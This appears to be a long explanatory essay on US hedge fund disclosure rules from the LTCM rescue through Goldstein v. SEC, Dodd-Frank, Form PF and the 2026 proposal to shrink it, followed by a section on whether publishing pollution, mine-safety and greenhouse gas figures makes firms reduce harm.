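In September 1999 Representative Richard Baker introduced a Hedge Fund Disclosure Act, which would have made large unregulated funds report regularly to the Federal Reserve and let the public see at least part of the reports. Congress did not pass it, or any other bill to make hedge funds disclose more, in the decade after LTCM's rescue. The rescue had cost taxpayers nothing, and banks had tightened their terms on their own, though the Working Group noticed as early as April 1999 that banks were starting to loosen them again. Congress did act on the group's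 bankruptcy proposals in 2005, making it easier for lenders to cancel their contracts with a failed fund and sell its collateral without waiting for a court.

### The SEC turns to investor protection

According to MacHarg, when regulators returned to hedge funds in 2002 and 2003, their concern had shifted from systemic risk to investor protection. The accounting fraud at Enron had made officials anxious about small investors, and many people who had lost money in the falling stock market were looking for alternatives. Some could now buy into "funds of hedge funds", which pool smaller sums and invest them in several hedge funds. About 18 of these were open to the general public in 2003, and many accepted investments as small as $25,000.

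The SEC's staff used the agency's subpoena power to study the industry and published *Implications of the Growth of Hedge Funds* in September 2003. The staff recommended that hedge fund advisers register with the SEC. In October 2004 the SEC voted three to two to adopt a rule requiring this.

The SEC based the rule on three changes since LTCM. Hedge fund assets had grown by 260% between 1999 and 2004. Less wealthy people were becoming exposed to hedge funds, either directly or through funds of funds or their pensions. The SEC was also bringing more fraud cases, with 51 in five years. Registration would give the SEC a list of advisers and the right to inspect them. Registered advisers could generally charge a share of the profits only to clients worth at least $1.5 million or with $750,000 under the adviser's management. The SEC majority compared inspections to tax audits, which deter cheating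 even though most people are never audited.

Two commissioners, Cynthia Glassman and Paul Atkins, dissented. Atkins, now the SEC's chairman, explained his objections in a lecture, *Protecting Investors Through Hedge Fund Advisor Registration* (2006). He thought the fraud figures were weak evidence. Most of the advisers in the 51 cases were too small for the SEC to register, had already registered in some capacity, or had broken the law by not registering. The staff's own study had found no evidence that hedge funds committed more than their share of fraud or that many ordinary investors had money in them. Pension funds employed experts and on average had only about 1% of their money in hedge funds.

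He also thought the rule would use inspectors badly. The SEC had about 500 of them for some 8,000 mutual funds and nearly 10,000 advisers. He said that moving them from protecting more than 90 million mutual fund investors to watching over perhaps 200,000 rich ones was like sending police patrols to gated estates that already had private guards. Routine inspections had recently failed to detect serious trading abuses at mutual funds, so there was little reason to expect them to catch a clever thief at a hedge fund.

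Atkins argued that if the SEC wanted information, it could ask the large securities firms that served hedge funds, or require a short annual form. To protect small investors, it could raise the wealth threshold for accredited investors. Advisers could also avoid the rule by locking up investors' money for more than two years. About a quarter of advisers were not registering, and some had lengthened their lock-ups, which made it harder for dissatisfied investors to leave.

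Atkins was most persuasive about systemic risk. He recalled that supporters of registration had raised the issue early on, then dropped it because the Advisers Act gave the SEC no effective way to deal with it. The Act sets no minimum capital and no limit on debt. The registration form contained little that a careful investor would not already know, and it could not have helped anyone foresee another LTCM.

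His confidence in sophisticated investors is harder to accept. LTCM's investors and lenders included some of the most expert institutions in the world, and by most accounts they had barely examined how it managed its risks. But the dissenters could reply that this failure showed banks should be more careful with their own money, and that SEC inspections every few years would not have made them more careful.

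### Goldstein v. SEC

Phillip Goldstein, who co-owned a firm that advised a hedge fund, challenged the rule in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In June 2006, three judges unanimously struck it down in *Phillip Goldstein, et al. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*.

The case depended on the meaning of "client". Congress had exempted advisers with fewer than 15 clients. Each fund had counted as one client, and even the largest managers usually ran fewer than 15 funds. The SEC could not change the number 15 because it was in the statute, so its rule required advisers to count each investor in a fund as a client. This put most hedge fund advisers over the limit.

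The SEC argued that because the Act did not define "client", the word was ambiguous and the agency could choose any reasonable meaning. At the time, courts generally deferred to agencies on unclear statutes. The judges replied that a word can be clear without a definition, and that an agency cannot pick whichever meaning it likes just because a word has several.

They then looked at how the Act used the word "client". The Act defined an adviser as someone paid to advise others about securities, but hedge fund investors get no such advice. Investors hand over their money, and the manager decides what to do with it. A 1970 amendment to the Act also made sense only if an investment company's shareholders were not clients. But a 1980 amendment suggested that Congress thought the word uncertain, so the court did not rest its decision on the text alone. It held that even if the text allowed the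 SEC's reading, the reading was unreasonable.

The court's main reason was that an adviser could not always fulfil a duty to act in the best interests of both a fund and each of its investors. If a fund is close to bankruptcy, the adviser should do everything possible to keep it going, but the best advice for an individual investor might be to get out. The SEC answered that it was changing only how advisers counted clients, not whom they had to serve. The judges saw no reason why "client" should mean one thing in the section on duties and another in the section on registration.

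The SEC had also contradicted its own earlier position. In 1985 and 1997 it had said that an adviser who manages a pool of money for investors as a group has one client, the pool. A change in the relationship between advisers and investors could have justified a new position, but the SEC instead cited the growth of hedge funds, the pension money invested in them and fraud, none of which made an investor more like a client.

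The SEC had suggested that Congress meant to exempt only small advisers, and that hedge funds were now too important nationally to qualify. The court doubted that Congress had meant this. Even if it had, the court said, the number of investors in a fund "reveals nothing about the scale or scope of the fund's activities". A fund's importance to national markets depended on its assets, debts and other financial measures.

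The SEC's rule would have required an adviser to register if its only fund had 15 investors, $30 million and no debt, but not if its only fund had 14 investors and $100 billion in assets, nearly all bought with borrowed money. The court also found it odd that a fund with 100 or fewer investors was small enough to escape the strict Investment Company Act, yet 15 investors were enough to bring its adviser under the milder Advisers Act.

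The judges accepted that the SEC might want "a hook" for closer regulation of hedge funds, but held that it could not create one by changing the meaning of a word. They did not say that the funds were harmless or that Congress could not regulate them.

The SEC did not appeal. In 2007 it adopted a rule that made it clearly illegal for an adviser to deceive a fund's investors, whether or not they were clients. Wulf Kaal and Dale Oesterle write in *The History of Hedge Fund Regulation in the United States* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that most advisers who had registered because of the 2004 rule withdrew their registrations.

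### The 2008 crisis

Two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns had borrowed heavily to buy securities backed by risky American mortgages. They collapsed in the summer of 2007, among the first failures of the financial crisis. In March 2008 other hedge funds helped bring down Bear Stearns itself by withdrawing the cash they kept there. Later that year many funds had to sell assets quickly to repay lenders and investors, which pushed prices down further.

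Still, hedge funds were probably not the main cause. Banks and mortgage companies had made the bad loans, and banks had packaged and sold them. The firms whose troubles did most to spread the panic were Lehman Brothers, which had more than $600 billion in assets when it failed in September 2008, and the insurer AIG, which had guaranteed huge amounts of mortgage debt. About 1,500 hedge funds closed in 2008, according to the data firm Hedge Fund Research, but the government did not have to rescue any of them. Lehman, Bear Stearns and AIG were all reporting companies that had published accounts for years, so the crisis gave little reason to think that public disclosure was enough to keep a financial firm safe.

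The Senate Banking Committee acknowledged in its 2010 report on the reform bill that people generally did not blame hedge funds for the crisis. It argued for including them because regulators would need to know in a future emergency how large the funds were, what they held and to whom they owed money. In 2008 nobody had this information for the whole industry. This argument is narrower and easier to defend than blaming hedge funds for the crisis. LTCM had already shown that one fund could threaten markets while every lender's records looked normal.

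### Title IV of the Dodd-Frank Act

In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which repealed the 15-client exemption in its Title IV. An adviser that manages only private funds now generally has to register once it manages $150 million in assets in the United States, however many funds or investors it has. Congress exempted advisers to venture capital funds, which usually borrow little.

The new trigger is close to the measure of a fund's importance that the court had called sensible. It also partly accounts for debt, because the SEC counts a fund's assets before subtracting what it owes. A fund with $10 million from investors and $140 million of borrowed money would bring its adviser to the $150 million threshold. But that is far too little to endanger the financial system, and LTCM had more than 800 times as much. The low threshold makes more sense for supervising advisers and protecting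 their investors.

Congress also settled the dispute over who counts as a "client", partly in the court's favour. It confirmed that the SEC may define terms in the Advisers Act, but barred the agency from defining a private fund's investors as the adviser's clients under the Act's main fraud provisions if the fund itself is the client.

The most important change was that Title IV let the SEC require records and reports from advisers to assess systemic risk, as a purpose separate from protecting investors. The SEC no longer has to justify rules about market risk as protection for wealthy investors. The records must cover, among other things, each fund's assets, borrowing, trading positions and exposure to the firms it deals with. This is much closer to the information that LTCM's lenders and regulators lacked in 1998.

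The Working Group had wanted hedge funds' reports to be public so that lenders and investors would restrain the funds, but Congress chose confidential reporting. Advisers send the information to the SEC, now mostly on Form PF, and the SEC shares it with the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators that the same Act created to watch for threats to the financial system. A fund's lenders cannot read the reports, so regulators have to identify any dangers from the reports and act on them.

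## What have hedge fund reports to regulators achieved?

Since 2012, most large hedge fund advisers in the United States have filed both Form ADV and Form PF with the SEC. Form ADV is the registration form for investment advisers. It mainly serves investors and, unlike Form PF, is available for anyone to read online.

### What advisers report

Form ADV describes the adviser more than its investments. The adviser lists its owners, its conflicts of interest and its recent legal or disciplinary trouble. It also names each private fund it runs and gives the fund's gross assets, number of investors, auditor and prime broker (the bank or securities firm that lends to the fund and holds its assets). The form does not show what a hedge fund has bought or how much it owes.

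Form PF covers hedge funds' debts and trading. Advisers registered with the SEC must file it if they manage at least $150 million in private funds. Most file once a year, but those with at least $1.5 billion in hedge funds count as large and file every quarter. These large advisers give the most detail about individual funds with net assets of $500 million or more.

Debevoise's *Form PF Amendments Signal Slimmer Private Fund Reporting* (2026) explains that the category of "hedge fund" can include any private fund whose documents allow it to sell short or to borrow more than half its net assets, even if it never does. Some private equity funds therefore report as hedge funds.

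A large adviser reports how much each of its bigger funds has borrowed, what collateral the fund has posted and who its main lenders are. The adviser also reports how quickly the fund could sell its assets, how soon its investors could withdraw, and how long its lenders have committed their money. Suppose a fund could sell only 20% of its assets within a week, while its lenders could demand half their money back overnight. A regulator who compares these figures can see that a panic would put the fund in trouble, even if it is profitable today.

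A large adviser files its quarterly report up to 60 days after the quarter ends, which is too late for a crisis that lasts two weeks. In May 2023 the SEC therefore adopted a rule requiring large advisers to report serious events as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours at most. Since December 2023, they have had to report when one of their bigger funds loses 20% of its value within ten business days, cannot meet a lender's demand for collateral, loses its prime broker, has a serious breakdown in its operations, or receives withdrawal requests for more than half its net assets.

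The CFTC, economists at the Federal Reserve and the Office of Financial Research, which is the Financial Stability Oversight Council's research arm, can use Form PF data. Congress may ask for filings but must keep them confidential. The public cannot get filings through a freedom of information request, but the SEC publishes quarterly totals for the industry.

### Did registration protect investors?

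A 2004 registration rule required hedge fund advisers to file Form ADV by February 2006, four months before the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down. In *Mandatory Disclosure and Operational Risk* (2008), Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann and colleagues matched the filings with a commercial database covering more than 2,000 funds to find out whether the forms revealed anything that lenders and investors did not already know.

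The researchers studied operational risk, the risk that investors lose money through fraud, conflicts of interest or poor management rather than through bad investments. They treated an adviser's past legal or regulatory trouble as a sign of this risk. Advisers with such a record also had more conflicts of interest, such as a link to a brokerage that could profit from the fund's trades.

Funds whose advisers had bad records borrowed less and had more concentrated ownership. Brown and colleagues inferred that lenders and some large investors already knew about the risk and had limited their involvement. But funds that did well attracted new money just as readily when their advisers had bad records, so the investors supplying it either did not know about the records or did not think they mattered.

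This partly supports Atkins, who had argued in his dissent that Form ADV would contain little news for a careful investor, but it also suggests that many investors were not that careful. *Predicting Fraud by Investment Managers* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2012) found that the form could have helped them. The study used past filings by investment advisers of all kinds to estimate which firms were most likely to commit fraud. An investor who avoided the riskiest 5% of firms would have avoided 29% of the fraud cases and over 40% of the money lost to fraud. The calculation needed years of old filings, which the SEC did not make easy to obtain.

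In *Hedge Fund Regulation and Fund Governance*, Colleen Honigsberg (2019) tested whether the rules made hedge funds more honest about their returns. She used three changes in the law: advisers came under the rules in 2006, the court released them that summer, and the Dodd-Frank Act brought many back in. Each change applied to some advisers but not others, so she could compare the two groups over time.

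Honigsberg could not observe lies directly, so she looked for suspicious patterns in reported returns. One well-known pattern is a shortage of small losses. If a fund reports a gain of 0.1% far more often than a loss of 0.1%, its manager may be rounding up bad months. One innocent explanation is that performance fees shrink gains but not losses, as Philippe Jorion and Christopher Schwarz pointed out in *Are Hedge Fund Managers Systematically Misreporting? Or Not?* (2014). A fund that gains 0.5% and pays a fifth of it in fees reports 0.4%, while a loss of 0.5% stays as it is, so small gains pile up just above zero. The pattern alone therefore does not show that a fund is dishonest. Fees are less of a problem for Honigsberg's comparison, because the fee formula did not change when the law did.

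She found that funds misreported less when the rules applied to their advisers. Funds also hired or changed auditors, and she concluded that having to disclose their arrangements had pushed them to improve. Advisers probably do not want to disclose publicly that they lack an independent audit. But registration also brought inspections and stricter rules on safeguarding clients' money, and those rules encourage independent audits, so disclosure may not explain all of the improvement.

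Registration did not stop Bernard Madoff's fraud, the biggest of the period. Madoff, whose clients included several hedge funds, registered as an investment adviser in 2006 and filed a false Form ADV. The SEC had not inspected his advisory business when he confessed in December 2008. A public form can improve the conduct of managers who worry about being caught, but only if someone checks it.

### The rules the Fifth Circuit struck down

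In August 2023 the SEC tried to give investors in private funds more information and stronger rights. It voted three to two to adopt rules requiring registered advisers to send investors quarterly statements of each fund's fees, expenses and performance, and to have every fund audited yearly. The rules also restricted special deals for favoured investors, such as letting one investor withdraw early when this would hurt the others.

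The SEC argued that even pension funds and universities often could not get this information by bargaining. A pension fund can walk away from a manager who refuses to itemise expenses, but a manager with many willing investors can easily replace it. Trade associations replied that institutions with lawyers could decide for themselves which terms to accept, and that their members would pass on the cost, which the SEC itself estimated at $5.4 billion.

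The associations sued in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In June 2024, in *National Association of Private Fund Managers v. SEC*, three judges unanimously struck down all the rules. Like the D.C. Circuit in 2006, they ruled that the SEC had gone beyond what Congress had authorised.

The SEC had relied on two provisions of the Advisers Act. Congress added the first in the Dodd-Frank Act to promote clear disclosure to "investors" and to let the SEC ban harmful sales practices and conflicts of interest. The SEC said that "investors" included those in private funds. The judges read the word in context, since the surrounding provisions dealt with retail customers (ordinary people who take personal financial advice) and Congress had dealt with private funds in a different part of Dodd-Frank.

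The other provision allows the SEC to define fraudulent practices and adopt rules reasonably designed to prevent them. The judges held that the SEC had not explained which fraud its rules would prevent, or how. A manager who sends no quarterly statement is not committing fraud if the contract does not require one.

The SEC did not appeal. Form PF survived because Congress had expressly authorised it. The SEC can therefore require an adviser to tell the government how much a fund owes, but under this ruling it cannot use those two provisions to make the adviser tell the fund's own investors what they are paying in fees. Fraud law and whatever terms they negotiate still protect those investors. The court found that Congress had left private fund investors to rely on such terms, but it did not find that the terms were adequate.

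### What Form PF showed about hedge funds

One early benefit was a better estimate of the industry's size. Commercial databases include only funds that choose to report, and many successful funds choose not to, because they don't need new investors. *The Hedge Fund Industry Is Bigger (and Has Performed Better) Than You Think* (Daniel Barth, Juha Joenväärä and colleagues, 2020) combined those databases with Form PF data and estimated that hedge funds worldwide managed at least $5.2 trillion of investors' money in 2016, over 40% more than the highest earlier estimate.

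The most useful work with Form PF concerns March 2020, when the market for US government bonds, or Treasuries, nearly stopped functioning as the pandemic spread. Investors normally buy Treasuries in a crisis, but this time so many sold them to raise cash that prices fell and dealers struggled to find buyers. The Federal Reserve bought more than $1 trillion of Treasuries within about a month to stabilize the market.

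Many hedge funds had been betting on the small gap between the price of a Treasury bond and the price of a futures contract for delivery of a similar bond. For example, a fund might buy a bond for $100, using $98 borrowed against the bond and $2 of its own, and lock in a profit of 10 cents by selling a three-month futures contract. The 10 cents is a 5% return on the fund's money in three months. But if the bond temporarily falls by $1 relative to the contract, the fund has lost half its money on paper and must find cash for its lender or the futures exchange. LTCM had made the same kind of bet in the 1990s.

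In *Hedge Fund Treasury Trading and Funding Fragility* (2021), Mathias Kruttli, Phillip Monin and colleagues used Form PF to trace hedge funds' Treasury trading. The funds' gross exposure to Treasuries, which adds together bets on rising and falling prices, doubled between 2018 and February 2020, to $2.4 trillion. In March the average hedge fund that traded Treasuries lost about 7% and cut its exposure by nearly 20%.

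The funds had retreated mostly by choice, to build up cash, rather than because banks had stopped lending. Form PF identifies a fund's main lenders, so the researchers could check this. They found that the funds' borrowing against Treasuries had stayed roughly level, as had the collateral lenders demanded. The largest and most heavily regulated dealers had provided a disproportionate share of the credit. The funds ended the month with about 20% more cash, although few investors had withdrawn money. Funds whose investors could leave at short notice built up the most.

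If banks had stopped lending to hedge funds, regulators might have considered loosening bank rules so that banks would keep lending in the next crisis. The study gives little support for that and points instead to how much cash funds hold and how quickly their investors can leave. Nobody could have worked this out from market prices alone. But the study came out more than a year after the panic, and it could not settle how much the funds' selling had worsened the panic, because foreign governments and mutual funds were also selling heavily.

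Form PF has also exposed errors in other official figures. Federal Reserve economists reported in *The Cross-Border Trail of the Treasury Basis Trade* (2025) that the government's statistics on foreign investment had missed about $1.4 trillion of Treasuries held by hedge funds registered in the Cayman Islands.

### Risks the form can miss

In *Gauging Form PF*, a study for the Office of Financial Research, Mark Flood, Phillip Monin and Lina Bandyopadhyay (2015) built hypothetical portfolios that would produce similar answers on the form and calculated how much their risks could differ. They found that funds with quite different risks could look alike to a regulator.

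The problem comes from adding positions together. Suppose two funds each own $1 billion of shares and have sold short another $1 billion. One owns shares in an airline and has bet against a similar airline, so a general fall in airline shares barely affects it. The other owns shares in small technology companies and has bet against supermarkets, so it could lose heavily if technology shares fall while supermarket shares hold steady. Both funds would report the same totals. Other answers on the form, such as an adviser's estimate of how a market fall would affect the fund, may reveal some of the difference. Because the study used invented portfolios, it shows that regulators could be misled but not how often they are.

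Some investors that can cause large losses do not file these reports. Archegos Capital Management, which invested the personal fortune of the trader Bill Hwang, collapsed in March 2021 and cost its banks more than $10 billion. It did not have to file Form PF with the SEC because the Dodd-Frank Act had exempted firms that manage a single family's money. As with LTCM, each bank knew about its own contracts with the firm but not about the very similar ones at other banks.

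### What regulators did with the information

The Oversight Council reviewed hedge fund borrowing in 2016 and concluded that no single regulator had all the information it needed to judge the funds' risks. It set up a working group, which lapsed until the Treasury revived it in 2021. The Council can place a dangerous financial firm under Federal Reserve supervision, but it has never done this to a hedge fund. The Federal Reserve uses Form PF to track hedge funds' leverage in its regular financial stability reports.

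The SEC addressed the problems in the Treasury market more directly. In December 2023 it adopted a rule to move many more Treasury trades, including hedge funds' borrowing against Treasuries, through a clearing house, which stands between the two sides and collects collateral from both. In February 2024 it adopted a second rule that would have required some of the most active Treasury traders, potentially including hedge funds, to register as dealers, but a federal court in Texas struck it down that November. Form PF's confidential data helped officials understand the market, but the events of March 2020 had already made it largely clear that the market had a problem.

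The SEC and the CFTC also use the form to examine and investigate individual private fund advisers, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Narrowing Hedge Fund Reporting Requirements* (2026). In 2018 the SEC fined 13 advisers $75,000 each for failing to file over several years, which suggests that the agency had been slow to notice missing reports.

Regulators know far more about hedge funds than they did in 1998, but there is much less evidence that they have used this knowledge to prevent harm. The public record contains no clear case in which a Form PF filing led an authority to defuse a dangerous position in time. The build-up in Treasury trading before March 2020 was visible in the filings, and it continued until the panic that month.

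But the reports might succeed without the public knowing. If an official reads a report and calls a bank, and the bank then demands more collateral from its client, nobody outside finds out. Nor would they find out if the official read the report and did nothing. Outside researchers cannot repeat the government's studies with the original filings or check how many of the filings are wrong.

### The plan to collect less

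In February 2024 the SEC and the CFTC adopted amendments requiring more detail from advisers. Advisers would, for example, have to report separately on linked funds that they could previously combine, and look through a fund's holdings in other funds to the underlying assets. They have not yet had to comply. The CFTC and SEC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026) records four postponements, which moved the deadline from March 2025 to July 1, 2027. The first two gave advisers time to deal with practical difficulties. The third gave the agencies time to review the whole form, and the fourth, on August 31, to consider a new plan to shrink it.

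They had proposed that plan in April. The two main changes, according to the SEC's fact sheet, *Proposed Amendments to Form PF* (2026), would raise the threshold for filing from $150 million to $1 billion in private funds managed, and the threshold for counting as a large hedge fund adviser from $1.5 billion to $10 billion in hedge funds managed. The SEC (2026) said almost half of current filers would no longer have to file, but the form would still cover over 90% of private funds' gross assets. The number of large hedge fund advisers would fall by about two-thirds, according to Latham & Watkins' *SEC and CFTC Propose Significant Amendments to Private Fund Reporting Requirements* (2026).

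Hester Peirce, then an SEC commissioner, argued for the cuts in *“PF” Stands for Please Fix* (2026). She thought Form PF produces a great deal of data at great expense without giving a useful picture of private funds, because it has moved away from its original purpose of monitoring systemic risk. She also noted that the thresholds date from 2011, while private funds' gross assets have more than tripled since 2013. The Investment Adviser Association, a trade body for advisers, also backed the higher thresholds in a letter to both agencies (*IAA Supports Form PF Proposal to Raise Filing Thresholds, Recommends Tailored Improvements*, 2026).

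Experience with the form supports part of this case. In 2023 the SEC also began requiring private equity advisers to report certain events each quarter, such as investors removing a fund's manager. After more than two years, the agencies decided that these events mostly reflected individual firms' affairs and did not necessarily signal wider trouble. They would drop those reports. They would also drop figures on how lenders reuse a fund's collateral, which Latham & Watkins describes as persistently unreliable.

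The size of the increase is harder to justify by growth alone. Tripling the old thresholds would give $450 million and $4.5 billion, less than half of what the agencies propose. A $1 billion filing threshold still seems reasonable for spotting systemic risk, since an adviser with $300 million is unlikely to destabilise the financial system by itself. But many small funds can make the same bet, and regulators would no longer see some of them. Small advisers also matter for fraud, as Atkins recognised in a 2006 lecture. Debevoise notes that they would still report some information on Form ADV.

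The $10 billion threshold carries more risk. Advisers managing between $1.5 billion and $10 billion in hedge fund assets would file once a year instead of quarterly and would no longer have to file the 72-hour reports. LTCM would still have counted as large, because the threshold includes assets bought with borrowed money. But the threshold does not include the full size of bets made through derivatives, so an adviser with $6 billion in assets and $60 billion of such bets could fall below it.

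Even the largest advisers would no longer have to report within 72 hours just because a fund could not meet a demand for collateral. The agencies expect other reports, such as those on very large losses or sharp rises in the collateral a fund must post, to reveal any failure that matters. They may be right, but a missed demand for collateral is one of the clearest signs that a fund is about to fail.

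SEC chairman Atkins, who supports the proposal, said that earlier amendments had often imposed costs without a matching benefit in how regulators used the data. He is in a position to know, but outsiders cannot check his claim because they don't see the filings or most of what officials do with them. In the August postponement, the CFTC and SEC acknowledged that if markets came under serious stress before July 2027, regulators would lack the extra information that the 2024 amendments would have provided.

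The agencies had not announced a final decision on the April proposal by early December 2026. Advisers were still filing the version of the form that predates the 2024 amendments, as Morrison Foerster's *Form PF Amendments Compliance Date Extension* (2026) confirmed in September. Peirce left the SEC on October 2, and National Law Review's *Regulatory Update and Recent SEC Actions* (2026) lists Atkins and Mark Uyeda as the only remaining commissioners. Chief Investment Officer's *SEC, CFTC Delay Hedge Fund Reporting Updates to 2027* (2026) reports that the Alternative Investment Management Association, a hedge fund trade body, expects the agencies to finish by the end of June 2027. Advisers would then have at least a year to comply.

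## Does publishing harms to outsiders make firms reduce them?

Hedge fund advisers send their most revealing reports only to officials. Laws on pollution, workplace injuries and greenhouse gases more often make the figures public, in the hope that neighbours, workers, campaigners or investors will respond. Researchers have tested several of these laws by comparing firms that had to publish with similar firms that did not. Most comparisons show some reduction in harm, though it is often smaller or less certain than the headline figure.

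### Reporting to people who are not investors

American companies report many specific facts to the public, but only securities law requires a general account of a business, and it does so for investors. Lipton wants lawmakers to recognise that other people need this information too, and to design reports for them. Reformers had already proposed that corporations report generally to the public in the Progressive Era, around the start of the twentieth century, and again in the 1970s. Both times the proposals turned into reports for investors, whom lawmakers expected to stand in for the rest of society.

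Lipton thinks investors do this badly, because they can use what they know for their own gain, even when it harms others. A shareholder in a warehouse company can see from the accounts that labour costs are rising and press managers to cut them, while a worker there may be unable to find out whether the warehouse's injury rate is worse than a competitor's.

Even people who think companies should put profit before society can support wider disclosure. Lipton (2022), in *Corporate Reporting*, describes the usual American view that managers should pursue profit and other people should make harmful conduct unprofitable. Regulators can fine a firm, customers can avoid it and employees can go elsewhere, but only if they know what it has done.

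The best-known sceptics are the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. They argue that such laws regularly fail because lawmakers, firms and readers must each do a long series of difficult things well.

Their later essay *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) adds that improving a form does not solve the problem. The US consumer finance regulator designed a clearer mortgage form that did well in laboratory tests. But a borrower signing for a real mortgage receives at least 50 forms, and no single agency has the power to reduce that number.

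Eric Orts, who teaches legal studies at the Wharton School, replied in *Defending Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review) that they had claimed too much. He accepted much of their evidence about loans and medical consent but named cases they had left out, including greenhouse gas reporting.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly attack legally required standard information for people facing a choice, such as borrowers or patients. A chemical plant's neighbour receives no form and may have no choice to make. One journalist or campaigner can read the plant's figures on behalf of a whole town, so it matters much less that most residents never look at them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider say that such go-betweens do not need disclosure laws. This is plausible for a website that compares interest rates, which lenders advertise anyway, but much less so for toxic releases, because outsiders can rarely measure what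 leaves a plant.

They also object that disclosure can drive out better regulation. This applies to pollution as much as to mortgages, since a legislature that has made factories publish their releases may feel less need to limit those releases.

Fung, Graham and Weil trace the steps from a firm's report to a change in its conduct, and they worry most about how users respond. They put particular weight on whether the information fits into decisions that people already make. A restaurant's hygiene grade fits easily, but figures on toxic releases do not, because few people regularly make decisions about a nearby factory.

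### The Toxics Release Inventory

On the night of December 2, 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people who lived nearby. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company that made the same chemical in Institute, West Virginia. In August 1985, a leak of a different chemical at Institute sent more than 100 people to hospital. Congress responded in 1986 by passing the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the Toxics Release Inventory.

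The Act requires a factory to report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical it releases into the air, water and land. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. After a phase-in period, the duty covered factories with at least ten full-time employees that made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. It applies to private and publicly traded firms alike, because Congress was concerned with danger to people near the site, which does not depend on who owns the factory.

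The inventory measures yearly releases, not the risk of a sudden accident, which is the kind of danger that led to it. A plant can halve its releases and still store enough gas to kill thousands of people in one night. Other parts of the Act address accidents by requiring plants to tell local emergency planners which hazardous chemicals they keep. Later rules on accident plans restricted what the public could see, for security reasons.

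EPA released the first figures in June 1989. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that listed companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. This was a small fraction of most of the companies' value, but it suggests that investors had learned something they expected to cost the companies money, perhaps through lawsuits or stricter rules.

*Information as Regulation* (1997), by Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, reported that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most went on to cut their releases by more than others in their industries. Their managers may have been responding to the fall in share price, or to regulators and campaigners alarmed by the same figures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the share price. Neither study could show how investors reacted to privately owned firms.

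Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. It is hard to say how much of this fall the inventory caused, because Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990 and EPA ran a voluntary programme in which companies promised to cut releases of 17 chemicals. The inventory also started everywhere at once, so there were no similar American factories outside it for comparison.

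Some of the reported fall may not have happened. The law generally lets plants estimate their releases instead of measuring them. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from EPA's air monitors and found that large reported cuts did not always coincide with cleaner air. The reported numbers for lead and nitric acid also had unusual patterns of first digits, a possible sign that plants had not reported accurately.

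Plants can also leave the inventory by falling just below a threshold. A factory that reduces its use of a chemical from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 may stop reporting, so its recorded releases drop to zero. Lori Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. A total in pounds also doesn't reflect how toxic each chemical is. A factory that replaces 1,000 pounds of a mild solvent with 100 pounds of a potent carcinogen cuts its total by 90% but may do more harm.

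The inventory probably reduced pollution, because it gave managers a new reason to look for waste and campaigners a new way to embarrass them. But the fall in reported releases is a poor measure of the inventory's effect.

### Mine safety in financial reports

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners on April 5, 2010. Congress was then working on the Dodd-Frank Act, and Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia added a section on mine safety. Mine owners that report to the SEC must now include serious safety citations and deaths in their annual and quarterly reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger at one of their mines, American companies must also announce it within four business days.

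This information was already public. The federal agency that inspects mines had been posting citations and injuries online since 2000, and inspection results usually appeared within a day. But the agency listed them mine by mine, so outsiders had to piece together a company's whole record, and few people visited the site.

In *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) studied what happens when already public information reaches a larger audience. They compared the mines of 151 SEC-registered owners with mines whose owners were not registered. Both groups faced the same inspectors and appeared on the same website.

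Citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% at the registered owners' mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%. But coal miners at the affected mines also produced less per hour, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue, or $9 million a year for a company with sales of $1 billion.

Investors seem to have been part of the reason. A company's shares fell 0.41% on average when it announced an imminent danger, and a finding of danger moved the price more when it appeared in an SEC filing than when it appeared only on the website. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings, especially funds that promised socially responsible investment.

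Public anger over the disaster might have pushed registered owners to improve even without the new reports. To test this, Christensen and colleagues looked at an earlier law covering every mine, which Congress passed after accidents killed 14 West Virginia miners in 2006. Registered and unregistered owners responded to that law in much the same way, so anger alone is less likely to explain the later difference. Mines report their own injuries, and some may have become more reluctant to do so, but citations, which inspectors write, fell by a similar amount.

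### Greenhouse gases

EPA's Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program covers about 8,000 American sites, typically those that emit at least 25,000 metric tons a year. It sets no limit on emissions. The sites began measuring in 2010, but EPA first published figures in January 2012, so researchers can study the effects of measurement and publication separately.

Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared American industrial sites with Canadian ones, which had been publishing their emissions for years. After EPA published the American figures, emissions from the American sites fell by 7.9% relative to the Canadian ones. There was no clear fall in the two years when sites measured their emissions and reported them only to EPA. But the main estimate for those two years is consistent with anything from a 3% cut to an 11% increase, so private reporting may have had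 a small effect that the study could not detect.

The figures' main users seem to have been managers at competing firms. The manager of a cement works knows roughly how much cement a local competitor sells. Once EPA publishes the competitor's emissions, the manager can work out which of the two plants burns more fuel per ton of cement. Sites that looked wasteful next to their competitors in the published 2010 figures cut their emissions more in 2012. The 2011 figures, which only EPA and the reporting firm could see at that point, did not predict those cuts once the 2010 figures were taken into account.

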